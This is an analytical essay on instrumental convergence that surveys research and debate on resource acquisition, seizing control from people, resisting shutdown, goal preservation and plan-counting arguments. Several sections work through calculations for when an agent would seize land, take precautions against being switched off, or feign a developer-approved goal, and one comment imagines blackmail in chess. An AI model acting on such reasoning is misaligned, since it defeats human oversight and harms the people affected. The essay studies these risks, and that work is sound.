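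This assumes that the task ends. Only so much medicine is useful in any week, whether the task is "deliver this week's medicines" or "make sure the hospitals never run out", but the second task could give a far-sighted planner a reason to secure supplies for decades.

### When resources are expensive

If the machine takes 100 units to acquire instead of 10 and still returns 1 per step, acquiring it gives a net gain only if more than 100 steps remain, or if γ is more than 100/101. However many units it takes, a long enough horizon makes the machine worth acquiring, provided it keeps working and the goal can keep using what it produces.

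Benson-Tilsen and Soares use similar reasoning to argue that a powerful agent with no concern for people wouldn't ignore the Earth. They cite estimates that a square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and holds, on average, about 100 million joules of chemical energy in plants and other living matter. Space has far more energy, but they argue that anyone who expects the agent to leave the Earth alone for that reason would have to show that taking the Earth's resources as well would use up more resources than it gained.

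This is right for an agent with capacity to spare. But suppose the agent has a fixed number of machines, each of which can collect 5 units per step in the asteroid belt or 1 unit on Earth. It should send them all to the asteroid belt, as long as there is room for them. It then has no unused machines, so no cheap lunch on Earth is compatible with its plan, and the theorems don't apply. If the machines can build more machines, however, a long plan leaves time for the best sites to fill up, which gives the agent a reason to use the worse ones. The greater abundance elsewhere may therefore only delay its use of the Earth, unless using the Earth would still not be worthwhile.

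Part of that cost is resistance from the people who live there, and how much it matters depends on how strong they are compared with the agent.

### When trade is cheaper than seizure

An agent can gather resources without making anyone else worse off. Tarsney points out that one agent can have power without another lacking it. If some friends are ordering a pizza and each would defer to any other's choice of toppings, each of them has absolute power over the pizza. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't defer to each other.

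An agent can gain more by cooperating with other agents than by using force against them. For this reason, earlier writers, including Waser and Hall, had argued that trade and cooperation are themselves useful for many goals. Thorstad also reports Gallow's suggestion that disempowering humans might reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that their agent would trade, but only while trade brings in more than force does. They think trade is likely to bring in more if the agent isn't much more powerful than humanity as a whole. An agent with what Bostrom calls a "decisive strategic advantage" might gain more by taking over the region.

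A longer horizon can favour trade over seizure. Suppose trading with a neighbour brings in 3 units per step, while robbing the neighbour brings in 100 units once and ends the trade. An agent that doesn't discount the future should rob the neighbour if it has 30 steps left but trade if it has 40, even if the robbery is certain to succeed. Looking further ahead makes this agent more cooperative because a trading partner, like other investments, returns more over a longer period.

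The comparison changes if seizure gives the agent permanent control of something productive. Suppose an attempt to seize the neighbour's land ends the trade either way, and yields 5 units per step for ever if it succeeds and nothing if it fails. If trade yields 3 units per step, the attempt is better than trading when its probability of success is more than 3/5. The number of steps cancels out, so looking further ahead makes no difference. But an agent that becomes strong enough to raise its chances from 50% to 70% should stop trading and attack, unless it cares about the neighbour or how it gets the land.

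## How working backwards from one goal produces general-purpose steps

The simplest growth models give the agent a machine that can do any kind of work. A real project needs particular things, such as a pump of the right size or a landowner's signature, so it isn't obvious why an agent with one goal would want anything general-purpose. Backward planning explains why it would. The planner starts from the goal, works out what has to be true just before it, and repeats this step until it reaches something it can do now.

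AI researchers often study planning in Blocksworld, a toy world where a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. *Ordered Landmarks in Planning* (Hoffmann, Porteous and Sebastia, 2011) uses a task in which block C has to end up on block A, and block B on block D, but D starts on top of C. To put C on A, the hand must be holding C, and it can only pick up C when nothing is on top of it. So the hand must first take D off, which it can do right away. Working backwards also helps the planner avoid wasted effort. Putting B on D straight away would achieve half of the goal, but the hand would have to move B again to get at C.

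In this framework, each action has preconditions, facts it makes true, and facts it makes false. A planner working backwards picks a fact from its list of required facts, finds an action that makes it true, and adds that action's preconditions to the list.

A landmark is a fact that is true at some point in every plan that reaches the goal. "C has nothing on top of it" is a landmark here, so an agent would have to clear C even if it searched forwards or found a plan by luck. This argument doesn't require counting other agents' goals. Unlike the plan-counting argument, it also doesn't require guessing which successful plan the agent will find, because all of them include the landmark.

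Finding landmarks can be very hard, so Hoffmann and colleagues only approximated them. Even so, when they used these landmarks to break tasks into smaller ones, the planner FF consistently ran faster across eight kinds of task, and the planner LPG ran faster in about half of them. The resulting plans were usually slightly longer.

### One project with many subgoals

Suppose an agent's only goal is to get clean water running from the taps of a hill town. Just before that happens, treated water has to be in the pipes. That requires a full reservoir, working pumps, connected pipes and people who can run the plant. Laying the pipes requires a trench, and the trench requires a route and the consent of several farmers. The route requires a survey, which the agent can request today by writing to a surveyor.

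| Subgoal | Money | Survey | Truck | Consent of landowners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build the reservoir | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Install the pumps | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Lay the pipes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train the operators | Yes | No | No | No |

The table covers only one goal, clean water, but money helps with every subgoal and a truck helps with three. Time and a working computer for the agent to run on would also help with every subgoal.

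A general-purpose step can be worthwhile if it serves several subgoals, even when no single subgoal would justify it. Suppose a road up the hill takes 12 days to build and saves 5 days on each large delivery. Two deliveries would save only 10 days, so the road is worth building only if there are at least three. Longer projects tend to have more subgoals, so they usually justify more steps like this.

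The number of subgoals matters here much as the number of goals does in the goal-counting argument. But the agent adds up the three deliveries because it will make all of them, whereas an agent in the goal-counting argument has only one of the goals in the pool. So the critics' point about training doesn't apply to this sum, however unusual the agent's goal is.

Uncertainty about the project gives the agent another reason to prefer general means. Suppose exactly one of three parts will break, the agent doesn't know which, and each replacement costs 4 units of money. Buying all three spares in advance costs 12 units, while keeping 4 units in reserve is enough to replace whichever part breaks, as long as the shops are open. The probabilities here, as in Kreps's tea and coffee example, describe the agent's own uncertainty.

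### Doorways and keys

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through reward, have studied something similar, which they call bottlenecks. A bottleneck is a small set of states that an agent must pass through to reach a larger region, such as a doorway between two rooms or the moment of picking up a key. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* calls these states convergently instrumental.

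*Accelerating Reinforcement Learning through the Discovery of Useful Subgoals* (McGovern and Barto, 2001) showed how an agent could find bottlenecks from its own experience. Counting every visit to a state doesn't work well, because a learner spends most of its time inside rooms and little in doorways. Counting only the first visit in each attempt makes the doorway stand out much better. Their method goes further by looking for states that appear in successful attempts but not in unsuccessful ones. The agent then learns a routine for reaching such a state and can use it as a single step in later plans. McGovern and Barto acknowledge that this won't help with every task, since some environments have no useful bottlenecks.

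Another method, skill chaining, is closer to backward planning. The agent first learns a skill that reliably reaches the goal from nearby, then one that reaches the places where the first skill works. It keeps adding skills until the chain extends back to the agent's starting point (Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues, 2025, *Discovering Temporal Structure*).

Badly chosen subgoals can make an agent learn more slowly than it would with none. Solway, Diuk and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Behavioral Hierarchy*, gave one simulated agent routines for reaching doorways and another routines for walking into corners. The first learned the shortest route much faster than an agent with no routines, and the second learned it much more slowly. They also found that the best subgoals for an agent that must travel between every pair of places in an environment tended to be bottlenecks. Their four experiments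 suggest that people find such subgoals without instruction, and *Learning to Decompose* reports similar preferences in neural networks that learn to navigate graphs.

If the goal is in the other room, a doorway is useful because every route to the goal goes through it, and we don't need to know about any other goal. A doorway can also be useful because it helps with many tasks. Solway and colleagues evaluate subgoals by averaging over many tasks, which is a form of counting goals. This is reasonable in their setting because the agent will face those tasks.

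Suppose a doorway joins two rooms of ten squares each. If we pick a starting square and a different destination at random, they are in different rooms in 200 of 380 cases, or just over half. An agent with a single errand may therefore never need the doorway. But if it has ten errands, each equally likely to be in either room, the chance that all ten are in the room where it starts is about one in a thousand. A long plan can make a shared means almost certain to be useful even when each step has only an even chance of requiring it. This assumes that the goal spreads the errands across both rooms. If the whole project is in one room, the agent has no use for the doorway, however long the project takes.

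### When to stop preparing

In *P₂B*, Kumar and Kokotajlo (2021) try to reduce all the usual instrumental goals to one. The name stands for "Plan to P₂B Better", meaning that a planner should bring about more or better planning towards its goal. If no obvious action reaches the goal, the planner can pass on an easier version of the problem, usually to its own future self. Staying alive keeps a planner with that goal in existence, resources give it better options, and information improves its plans. Even looking up from a phone to find a door handle is an example, because it leaves the walker's future self better placed to open the door.

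An obvious objection is that this reduction is trivial, since "better planning" seems to include anything that brings the goal closer. Kumar and Kokotajlo largely concede this and defend the idea as a useful way of thinking about agency. One commenter points out that we could just as easily say the reverse, that better planning serves to make use of resources. Another notes that an agent following an optimal policy stored as a lookup table couldn't get better at planning but might still avoid being destroyed. A reply is that anything that acts like a planner counts as one, which rescues the claim by making it even broader. The reduction is then hard to refute, but it doesn't help us predict which means an agent will use, such as hiring a surveyor or bribing one.

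A planner that always prepared and never acted would achieve nothing. Kumar and Kokotajlo say it should act directly on its goal whenever it sees an obvious way to achieve it. However, a reply in the comments suggests that for almost any goal, it is best to focus mostly on P₂B and put only a tiny amount of effort into the goal itself.

This seems too strong, because the right amount of preparation depends on how quickly its returns diminish, which we can't learn from the idea of planning alone. Suppose a job takes 60 hours, and the first hour of planning saves 8 hours of work, the next saves 4, and the savings keep halving. The agent should plan for three hours, because a fourth would only save the hour it took. If the job takes 600 hours and each hour of planning saves ten times as much, the agent should plan for seven hours. The longer job justifies more preparation, but preparation falls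 from about 6% of the total time to less than 2%. Where preparation compounds, as it does for machines that copy themselves, the agent should spend much longer on it.

Thinking also takes time and effort, and people seem to allow for this. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* presents a model in which people use a common set of subgoals for all the tasks in an environment, and choose them partly to reduce the computation that planning requires.

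### Does general ability require shared means?

*Instrumental convergence is what makes general intelligence possible* (tailcalled, 2022), a LessWrong post, makes a more ambitious argument. It begins with the "no free lunch" theorems, according to which every algorithm does equally well when averaged over all possible tasks. This holds even for arithmetic, because the possible tasks include tests that take away a point for every correct sum. General ability is possible only because the real world contains far more tasks that reward correct sums than tasks that punish them. More broadly, if every goal needed its own method, no method would be generally useful and there would be no general intelligence.

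On this view, the same subtasks make general intelligence possible and produce instrumental convergence. They also make AI worth building, since a system that can classify images in general is more useful than one that can classify only a single image. Tailcalled extends this to power, observing that an AI that could earn money by itself would be more useful than one that couldn't.

An advantage of this argument is that we don't need to draw goals from a pool to learn that real tasks have something in common. We can infer it from the existence of systems with fairly general abilities. But the tasks may not share a need for power. In the comments, Logan Zoellner proposes that general intelligence works because the world is simple enough to learn about, not because goals share means. Zoellner's example is an algorithm that has to play Go and factor large numbers on an abstract computer. There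 are no resources to acquire, but an algorithm that favours simple hypotheses should still do better than one that doesn't. Tailcalled replies that people use quite different algorithms for these two tasks, and that both tasks benefit from computing power.

Even if tailcalled is right, the argument moves rather quickly from skills to possessions. Arithmetic is useful for almost everything, and an agent can do any amount of it without leaving less for others, but when it takes land or electricity, others have less. An agent can also be good at acquiring power without having a reason to acquire it in a particular case.

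In a comment, Erik Jenner asks how much power-seeking a goal requires. An AI that develops a new technology may need laboratories and computers. Killing everyone who might interfere could raise its chance of success, but the developers don't need that increase and would rather the AI let them shut it off. Tailcalled partly agrees, but thinks it more useful to ask which kinds of power-seeking to limit. An AI could build a lot of infrastructure without using it against people.

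### From useful means to control over people

The water project needs a truck at the site on certain days, but the agent doesn't need to own the truck, let alone the company that makes trucks. If renting one costs 1 unit per day and buying one costs 80, an agent that needs it for 30 days should rent. Similarly, every plan that runs the pipe through a farm may require access to the land. That access is the landmark, and the agent can get it by asking instead of taking control of the land.

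When an agent's subgoals depend on the same resources, it can even become more careful with those resources. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Instrumental Goals Are A Different And Friendlier Kind Of Thing*, imagine someone whose only goal is to bake a chocolate cake and who has run out of cocoa. Smashing the eggs on the way out to buy cocoa would be foolish, because the cake still needs them. Similarly, when several chefs in a restaurant work towards the same final goal, each has a reason to leave clean plates and counter space for the others. Wentworth and Lorell hope that an agent built to respect such widely useful resources would stay out of most people's way, whatever they wanted.

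One commenter objects, however, that the chefs cooperate because they already want the same thing. Wentworth and Lorell accept that a chef who cares only about the restaurant might be happy to harm a taxi driver in another city. Another commenter suggests that an agent with many subgoals could manage them by giving everything an internal price, including iron ore and hours of robot time. If the agent cares only about its project, the price of a resource would reflect how much using it for one subgoal sets back the others. The farmers' losses would affect the price only if they affected the project.

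So shared needs give a planner a reason to acquire useful means, but not a reason to take control of people. Thorstad calls the stronger claim "Catastrophic Goal Pursuit" and asks for an argument strong enough to support it. The missing premise is that controlling people would serve the goal better than depending on them, even after counting the risks and everything else the agent cares about.

Suppose the farmers might withdraw their consent with probability q, which would ruin a project worth V to the agent. It could instead try to take control of the area, at an extra cost c, with a probability r of failing and ruining the project that way. Taking control is better only if

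(q − r)V > c

If q is 5% and r is 10%, the agent should rely on the farmers however much the project is worth. If r is only 1%, it should take control once V is more than 25 times c. A low r is part of what Tarsney means by a good chance of near-absolute power, and c includes any harm to the farmers that the agent cares about. The agent also has to consider its other options. If a binding contract would reduce the risk of losing access from 5% to 1%, taking control would no longer make the project safer.

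## Staying on course when obstacles, shutdown or a change of goal intervene

Many things besides the farmers' consent can fail in a project that takes years. Pumps break, suppliers go bankrupt, and the surveyor may find solid rock where the trench was planned. No planner can list every setback in advance, so the success of a long project depends largely on how the agent responds to each one.

The AI researcher Nate Soares argued in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things* (2023) that tasks like a novel engineering project or a long series of books full of foreshadowing involve steering a large and surprising world into one particular state. A system can do this reliably only if it keeps returning to the same target after each obstacle instead of chasing something new.

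The longer a task is, the more reliably a system must return to its original target after setbacks. Suppose it returns after 90% of them. It would complete a task with one setback 90% of the time, but a task with twenty setbacks only about 12% of the time. To complete the longer task 90% of the time, it would have to return after about 99.5% of setbacks.

Soares then defines a system as wanting an outcome "in the behaviorist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many starting points and despite many kinds of obstacles. A system could meet this definition without feeling anything. Nobody thinks that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to think so if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already meets the definition to some degree, since it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays.

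In the last step of the argument, Soares writes that if people try to switch off a system that can do very long tasks, "that's just another obstacle". By then, the system has become good at noticing obstacles and getting round them.

Soares admits that the link between long tasks and wanting seems almost tautological. If wanting a target just means reliably reaching it despite obstacles, a system that does this wants the target. The argument therefore depends mostly on the last step, which needs more support than Soares gives it. A system that can get round many kinds of obstacles won't necessarily get round every kind. A building contractor who copes with bad weather, missing parts and a bankrupt supplier doesn't usually look for a way round the client's decision to cancel, though contractors also have courts and their reputations to consider. In his review of the post, Steven Byrnes treats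 the step more cautiously, as something one might expect to happen, and mentions ways it might not, such as an agent that also wants to act with integrity.

### Whose target?

Soares separately claims that the target the system ends up with needn't be the one its developers trained it for. Evolution favoured humans who left more descendants, but humans came to want good meals, warm nights and admiring friends, and they later invented birth control. Soares expects an AI system's real target to be a similar mix of things that correlated with success in training, but acknowledges giving even less argument for this claim in the post than for the other.

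Either of these two claims could be true without the other. The first, that long tasks require persistence, is about planning and holds for any target. The second, that the target will probably be the wrong one, is about training, so it faces the same difficulties as the counting arguments. Human evolution is some evidence for the second claim, but it is a single case, and developers can inspect and correct their systems in ways that evolution couldn't.

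Soares worries about the case where the claims about persistence and targets are both true. If only the claim about persistence is true, the system persistently pursues what its developers intended. It could still resist them if they changed their minds, but they would have less reason to stop it. A system for which only the claim about targets is true has the wrong target but is easily deterred.

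*How could a machine end up with its own priorities?*, a later restatement on the website for Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, relies on the claim about persistence. Curing ageing seems to require an AI that is persistent and strategic enough to understand biochemistry very deeply. Companies will keep training for that kind of skill, so on this view their systems will become more driven whether or not they intend it.

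### How the risk of interruption grows

A planner can find a reason to avoid shutdown just by working out how likely an interruption is, even if it has no habit of removing obstacles. Suppose a project succeeds only if the agent completes every step, and each step carries a 1% chance that somebody stops the agent for good. At the start, the agent can take a precaution that rules out interruption but has a 5% chance of ruining the project.

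| Steps in the project | Chance of finishing without the precaution | Chance of finishing with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95.1% | 95% |
| 6 | 94.1% | 95% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 95% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 95% |
| 500 | 0.7% | 95% |

The precaution is worthwhile when there are six or more steps. How much the agent values the project makes no difference, because that value multiplies both columns. The number of other agents with the same goal doesn't matter either.

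More generally, if the chance of interruption is h per step and the precaution fails with probability r, the agent should take it when

(1 − h)ⁿ < 1 − r

where n is the number of steps. If the precaution were a fight with people who would win half the time, it would be worthwhile only from 69 steps on. But for any r below 1, some project is long enough. This is the main way in which a longer horizon strengthens the case for taking control in the water project. The chance that the farmers will withdraw their consent at some point grows with every year the agent depends on them, while the risk of a single attempt to take control may stay the same.

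This assumes the agent faces the risk at every step. If the owners instead review the project only once, with a 3% chance of cancelling it, the agent has a 97% chance of finishing however long the project is, and the precaution is never worthwhile.

The example also assumes that an unfinished project is worth nothing. If each step has its own value, as a week's delivery of medicines does, an agent that is interrupted loses only the value of the remaining steps. The precaution is then worthwhile when there are at least ten steps, rather than six. In this version, an agent with a discount factor below about 0.81 would never take the precaution, even if the deliveries could go on forever, because it gives too little weight to future deliveries.

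### What the calculation takes for granted

The agent also has to represent the interruption, be able to prevent it, and count being stopped as a failure.

Real planners may not do the first of these. A planner whose model of the world covers only pipes, pumps and trenches assigns no probability to being switched off. It calculates a 100% chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone and a 95% chance if it interferes, so it leaves the switch alone. It does so only because it can't foresee being switched off, so this may change as planners get better at predicting what will happen to their projects.

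Clark (2026) points out in *The Veto Variable* that the prospect of being overridden gives an agent an incentive only if it has some worthwhile way to make an override less likely. It could do this without hostility, by making itself indispensable, influencing the people in charge, or simply doing what they ask so that they have no reason to step in. In the example, suppose regular progress reports carry no risk and cut the chance of interruption from 1% to 0.1% per step. They are then better than the precaution for projects of up to 51 steps. In longer projects, the remaining risk of interruption adds up to more than 5%.

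Clark also argues that a benevolent goal doesn't remove the incentive. An agent that values human welfare has no reason to get rid of people, but it may still have a reason to make them less likely to use their power to stop it.

The requirement that being stopped counts as failure depends on the goal more than the other requirements do. In reply to Gallow, who found no general bias towards survival, Clark applies the single-goal argument for survival to any goal that requires the agent to keep operating for some time. The two results are compatible because Gallow's random desires include many that don't require the agent to keep running, and Clark's argument doesn't cover those. It also doesn't cover the robot whose reward is in Off or any goal that allows for being stopped.

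Clark adds the condition that the agent must regard its goal as settled and think that an override would correct neither the goal nor its own mistakes in pursuing it. A request to stop differs here from an obstacle like a broken pump, because people often ask for a halt when they have noticed something wrong with the goal or with how the agent is pursuing it.

Thorstad (2026) emphasizes this difference in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. Suppose finishing the waterworks is worth 1 if the water is clean and −20 if it poisons the town. If the agent thinks the chance of poisoning is 0.1%, carrying on is worth about 0.98. If an urgent request to stop raises that estimate to 10%, carrying on is worth −1.1, and the agent should stop. This works only if the agent treats poisoning as bad. An agent that cares only whether water comes out of the taps learns nothing relevant from the request except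 that somebody is about to interrupt it.

Thorstad also discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that describes an agent's choice about shutdown without counting goals. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make it less likely that anyone presses it, or try to press it itself. Under six conditions on its preferences and planning, the agent will reliably prevent pressing if it prefers what it expects to happen with the button unpressed, and will reliably try to press the button if it prefers what it expects after a press. The first case covers the chess robot, and the second covers the robot whose reward is in Off.

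One of the six conditions is that the agent cares only about what happens after it interferes with the button, not about whether it has interfered. Thorstad doubts that this would hold once people have asked the agent to shut down, if the agent has any concern for what they want. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something it has found on a walk, but drops it when told to, which shows that an agent can want to carry on and still stop when asked. The theorem doesn't establish whether a trained system would do the same, which depends on the system's goals.

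Arguments about existential risk depend on agents resisting shutdown even when their own actions are about to cause a catastrophe. An agent that usually avoids shutdown might accept it in that case because, as Thorstad observes, a catastrophe would also set back a great many goals.

### A model that only suggests the next step

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments on Soares's post that a system can be very good at answering "Which action would maximise X?" without wanting X. If somebody asks it about Y instead, it answers just as well. The user can change what the system pursues by changing the question, whereas arguments that AI is dangerous usually depend on people being unable to control what a system wants or to test it properly.

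Christiano suspects that the argument uses "want" in two senses. In the first, any system that completes a long task wanted to complete it. In the second, a system that wants something will undermine people's efforts to test and restrain it. The first doesn't imply the second. Christiano does expect more capable systems to be more likely to want things, but for a different reason. A system that earns high reward in many different settings probably wants the reward, or something that reliably goes with it. That could happen with short tasks as well as long ones.

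Defenders of Soares reply that nobody can get a complete long plan out of such a system in advance. Suppose a research project has ten successive experiments, each with ten possible results. A complete plan would have to cover ten billion sequences of results, and many of them would call for rethinking the subject. Something therefore has to keep making choices as the results come in.

This shows that the planning has to continue during the project, but it doesn't show that the model has a long-term goal. As Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, pointed out, people could ask the model again after each result. Greenblatt imagines a six-month project in which a person reviews an hour of the AI's work at a time and rates each action by how useful it looks for the project. Training on those ratings might produce a model that aims for actions reviewers will like rather than for a result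 six months away. The two models would behave differently if the surest way to finish the project were to disable the off switch, since a reviewer who noticed would presumably give that a terrible rating.

The usual answer is that the whole system then wants the outcome. Suppose a simple program runs the water project by asking a model every morning for the next step and carrying out the reply. When a pump breaks, the model suggests another pump, and when a supplier goes bankrupt, it suggests a different supplier. The model may have no interest in water, but an outside observer would see the combined system keep returning to the same target.

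Suppose the town council plans to switch the program off. If the morning question is "Which step would make it most likely that water runs from the taps?", a correct answer may be to keep the council from finding the switch. A model with no goals of its own could give that answer, because the danger comes from the question. If the question is "Which step would the council approve of?", the answer will be different, even if the project is just as long. So the calculation about interruption applies to any process that picks steps by their effect on a distant outcome, whether it runs inside one network or is spread over a model and a program.

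Christiano is right that ability at long tasks doesn't require a model with long-term wants of its own, although Soares's defenders are right that this doesn't make the combined system harmless. The difference still matters for safety, because the combined system's goal is a sentence that people can read and rewrite. Daniel Kokotajlo, who took Soares's side, agreed that wants of this kind would be much safer, but he treated whether wants will stay so easy to see and control as a separate question. Greenblatt accepted that they might not if the system's abilities came mainly from reinforcement learning rather than from a program that people designed.

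### Keeping the same goal

An agent can also fail to finish a project because its goal changes, whether its developers retrain it or it alters the goal on its own. If the goal has a 1% chance of changing in each step, and an agent with a new goal abandons the old project, the chances of finishing are the same as in the table. This is why Omohundro and Bostrom both include keeping one's goals intact on their lists.

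*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the usual argument that an agent concerned only with maximising its utility function will never choose an action that it predicts would alter that function. After the alteration, it would stop working towards what it now values.

For example, suppose an agent makes 10 paperclips per step and has 10 steps left. In the first step, it can make its paperclips in a way that also changes its goal to making cakes. It could make 20 cakes per step.

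| Choice | Value by the agent's present goal | Value by the goal it has at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the goal | 100 | 100 |
| Change to cakes after the first step | 10 | 190 |

The agent should refuse the change if it judges by its present goal. With only one step left, it would be indifferent, because both choices give 10 paperclips. With n steps left, keeping the goal yields 10(n − 1) more paperclips, so this advantage grows with the horizon. Gallow showed a bias towards keeping present desires when desires are drawn at random, but this comparison needs only the agent's present goal.

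The last column shows a different kind of agent, which judges each step by whatever it will value at the time. This agent should switch to cakes or, better still, to a goal that is already satisfied, such as wanting things to be exactly as they are. The usual argument therefore requires an agent that judges the future by its present goal.

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goal. They distinguish means-rationality, taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing one's ends for good reasons. Arguments for instrumental convergence appeal only to means-rationality, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) calls instrumental rationality. Southan and colleagues argue that an agent never violates means-rationality by abandoning its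 goal.

In one of Southan and colleagues' examples, as simplified by a critic, Marian has the goal of painting a wall blue, which will take her two days. She knows that she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day without pressing it, and on the second day she stops because she no longer cares about the wall. According to Southan and colleagues, she never fails to take a required means to a goal she has at the time, since she works on the wall while painting it is her goal and stops only after she has lost that goal.

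Southan and colleagues anticipate the objection that she went wrong on the first day, when she still wanted a blue wall and knew that without the button there wouldn't be one. They call this the delay objection. They accept that it is normally irrational to leave yourself without the means you will need later, but they make an exception when the missing means is the goal itself, because the agent no longer has the goal when it fails to achieve it.

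The critic, replying in a LessWrong discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, says that this misidentifies the mistake. On the critic's view, an agent is irrational about means when it doesn't take the means necessary to its goal. Failing to achieve the goal isn't enough, since a perfectly rational agent can be unlucky. For Marian on the first day, pressing the button is one of the necessary means.

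This reply seems right, and the exception is hard to limit to changes of goal. Suppose instead that Marian will die overnight unless she takes a pill. If she doesn't take it, she also won't have the goal when the wall goes unpainted. By the same reasoning, skipping the pill would not be irrational as far as the wall is concerned, although it is plainly a bad way to get the wall painted. Southan and colleagues would have to explain why losing a goal is different from losing everything else an agent needs.

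Southan states the paper's claim more modestly in the discussion. Preserving a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and Southan argues only that instrumental rationality doesn't forbid AI systems from abandoning their goals, not that they will. Southan also allows that an AI might keep its goals for other reasons, such as how its developers built it, but thinks this would support a narrower claim than Omohundro and Bostrom wanted, because they meant to describe any likely superintelligence, however alien.

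Much of this disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. A planner that judges the future by its present goal will press the button, because it predicts that the wall will otherwise go unpainted. A system might not press it if it has a goal only in a looser sense that doesn't govern how it judges the future. The timing problem changes nothing for the first kind of planner, but it is a fair reason not to assume that every intelligent system is one.

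Even such a planner will sometimes give up its goal because doing so serves that goal better. Suppose the paperclip maker would make 1,000 paperclips if nobody interfered, but its developers are 90% likely to switch it off before it makes any if it keeps its present goal. Keeping the goal then yields 100 paperclips on average. If adopting a goal they approve of, such as running a stationery business, would lead it to make 400, it should adopt that goal. Pretending to adopt it would be better still if the pretence had more than a 40% chance of working.

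## The claim that most successful plans are dangerous

Some writers argue that most ways to accomplish a very hard task involve gathering resources and removing threats, whoever or whatever does the planning. Unlike arguments from a single goal, this plan-counting argument does not start with an agent that wants something, because its proponents think the agent is a distraction.

### A time machine with no mind

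The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky. In a long online conversation in September 2021, Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether a system could be very good at planning without being dangerous. Yudkowsky recalled asking people to picture a paperclip maximiser as a malfunctioning time machine instead of a mind. In Arbital's *Time-machine metaphor for efficient agents*, the machine looks ahead to see how many paperclips would exist after each possible output, then gives the output that leads to the most. If that output is a design for nanomachines that kill the programmers, the machine still gives it. Yudkowsky called this "a fact about reality, not a fact about paperclip maximizers".

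Ngo asked about a planner that only writes plans for people to read. Yudkowsky replied that a plan steers the world towards some outcome no matter who carries it out, so the danger is in the work rather than in the system that does it. Ngo then suggested a planner that solves only hypothetical problems. Yudkowsky accepted that this could be somewhat safer, but pointed out that if somebody gave it a description of the real world as its next hypothetical, it would return dangerous plans even though nothing inside it had changed. The program that asks a model every morning for the next step on the waterworks has the same problem.

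### Sampling a plan at random

In MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023), a list of ten reasons for alarm, Rob Bensinger turned this into an explicit claim about proportions. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. Bensinger uses "plan" for any sequence of actions, including thoughts and written output, that pushes the world towards a state that is hard enough to reach. His example of a hard task is inventing fast whole-brain emulation, which means running a working copy of a human brain on a computer.

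Imagine all the plans that anyone could write down in some formal language. Pick one at random, weighted by length, and suppose you know only that it would achieve fast brain emulation. Bensinger claims that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone, because:

- A task this hard usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things.
- A plan is more likely to succeed if it also gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats.
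- People's bodies, food, water and air are resources, and people are potential threats, since they could build a rival AI with a different plan.

Bensinger concludes that the danger is "in the task itself". He says that the vast majority of successful plans are lethal, though not all of them. He thinks this seems wrong to us because nearly all the impressive plans we have seen came from humans, who share most of their values and ways of thinking.

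Ngo objected on Twitter that Bensinger had listed the core worry, agents pursuing goals, as a misconception. In the comments on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, one reader defended the framing, arguing that convergence is a property of problems, not of agents.

Another reader doubted that the lethal plans would dominate even in Bensinger's own sample. Weighting by length usually means halving a plan's weight for every extra bit it takes to write down. If a safe plan takes 1,000 bits and a plan that first takes over the world takes 1,010, the longer plan has 1/1,024 of the weight of the shorter one. But a plan that gathers far more resources than it needs can probably vary a lot and still work. If ten of its bits could take any value, there would be 1,024 versions of it, and together they would weigh as much as the safe plan. So the result depends on how much longer the dangerous plans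 are and how much they can vary, and nobody has worked this out for a task like brain emulation.

### Where the danger starts

*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased conversation with John Wentworth, applies similar reasoning to an oracle, an AI that only answers questions. If somebody asks it for a plan to cure cancer, Wentworth expects most of the plans that might work to involve acquiring resources, and most of those to do so in ways that are bad for people. Having a researcher read each plan and reject the bad ones might not solve this, because the researcher might not recognise a bad plan, and might have to read an enormous number to find a good one if good ones are rare.

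Ngo replied by substituting other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to proving the Riemann hypothesis, founding a billion-dollar company and taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, yet it clearly fails for chess, and Ngo guessed that it fails for the Riemann hypothesis too. He was willing to grant the argument for taking over the galaxy, but he asked why curing cancer should be more like that than like chess.

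One answer was that safety depends on how easy a task is and how isolated it is from the physical world. This is plausible, since proving a theorem requires no land or laboratories. But Ngo asked why the danger should begin at one level of difficulty and not at half or ten times that level.

Another commenter argued that even chess isn't safe if the oracle looks for the plan most likely to work. Such an oracle might advise asking the grandmaster how his trip to Madrid went, so he realises his opponent knows about his affair and loses on purpose. Ngo agreed that a more scheming system would win more reliably. But a chess program wins often enough without blackmail, so training a system to win doesn't have to produce one that uses blackmail.

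This exchange shows that we can't tell from a task's difficulty alone whether a planner will choose a dangerous plan. There are dangerous ways to win at chess, but chess programs don't use them, because they search only through moves on the board.

### Turner's reply

Zack Davis had said that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and not about AI psychology. Turner, whose theorems rely on counting goals, replied in January 2026 with an essay called *No instrumental convergence without AI psychology*. He uses "psychology" to mean anything that affects how an AI works out what to do next, including its goals, its search habits and any rules it follows.

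Turner replies that instrumental convergence is about most goals, whereas Davis and Bensinger's claim is about most of the plans that achieve one hard goal. He coined the name "success-conditioned convergence" for their claim, and admits that he took a while to see the difference.

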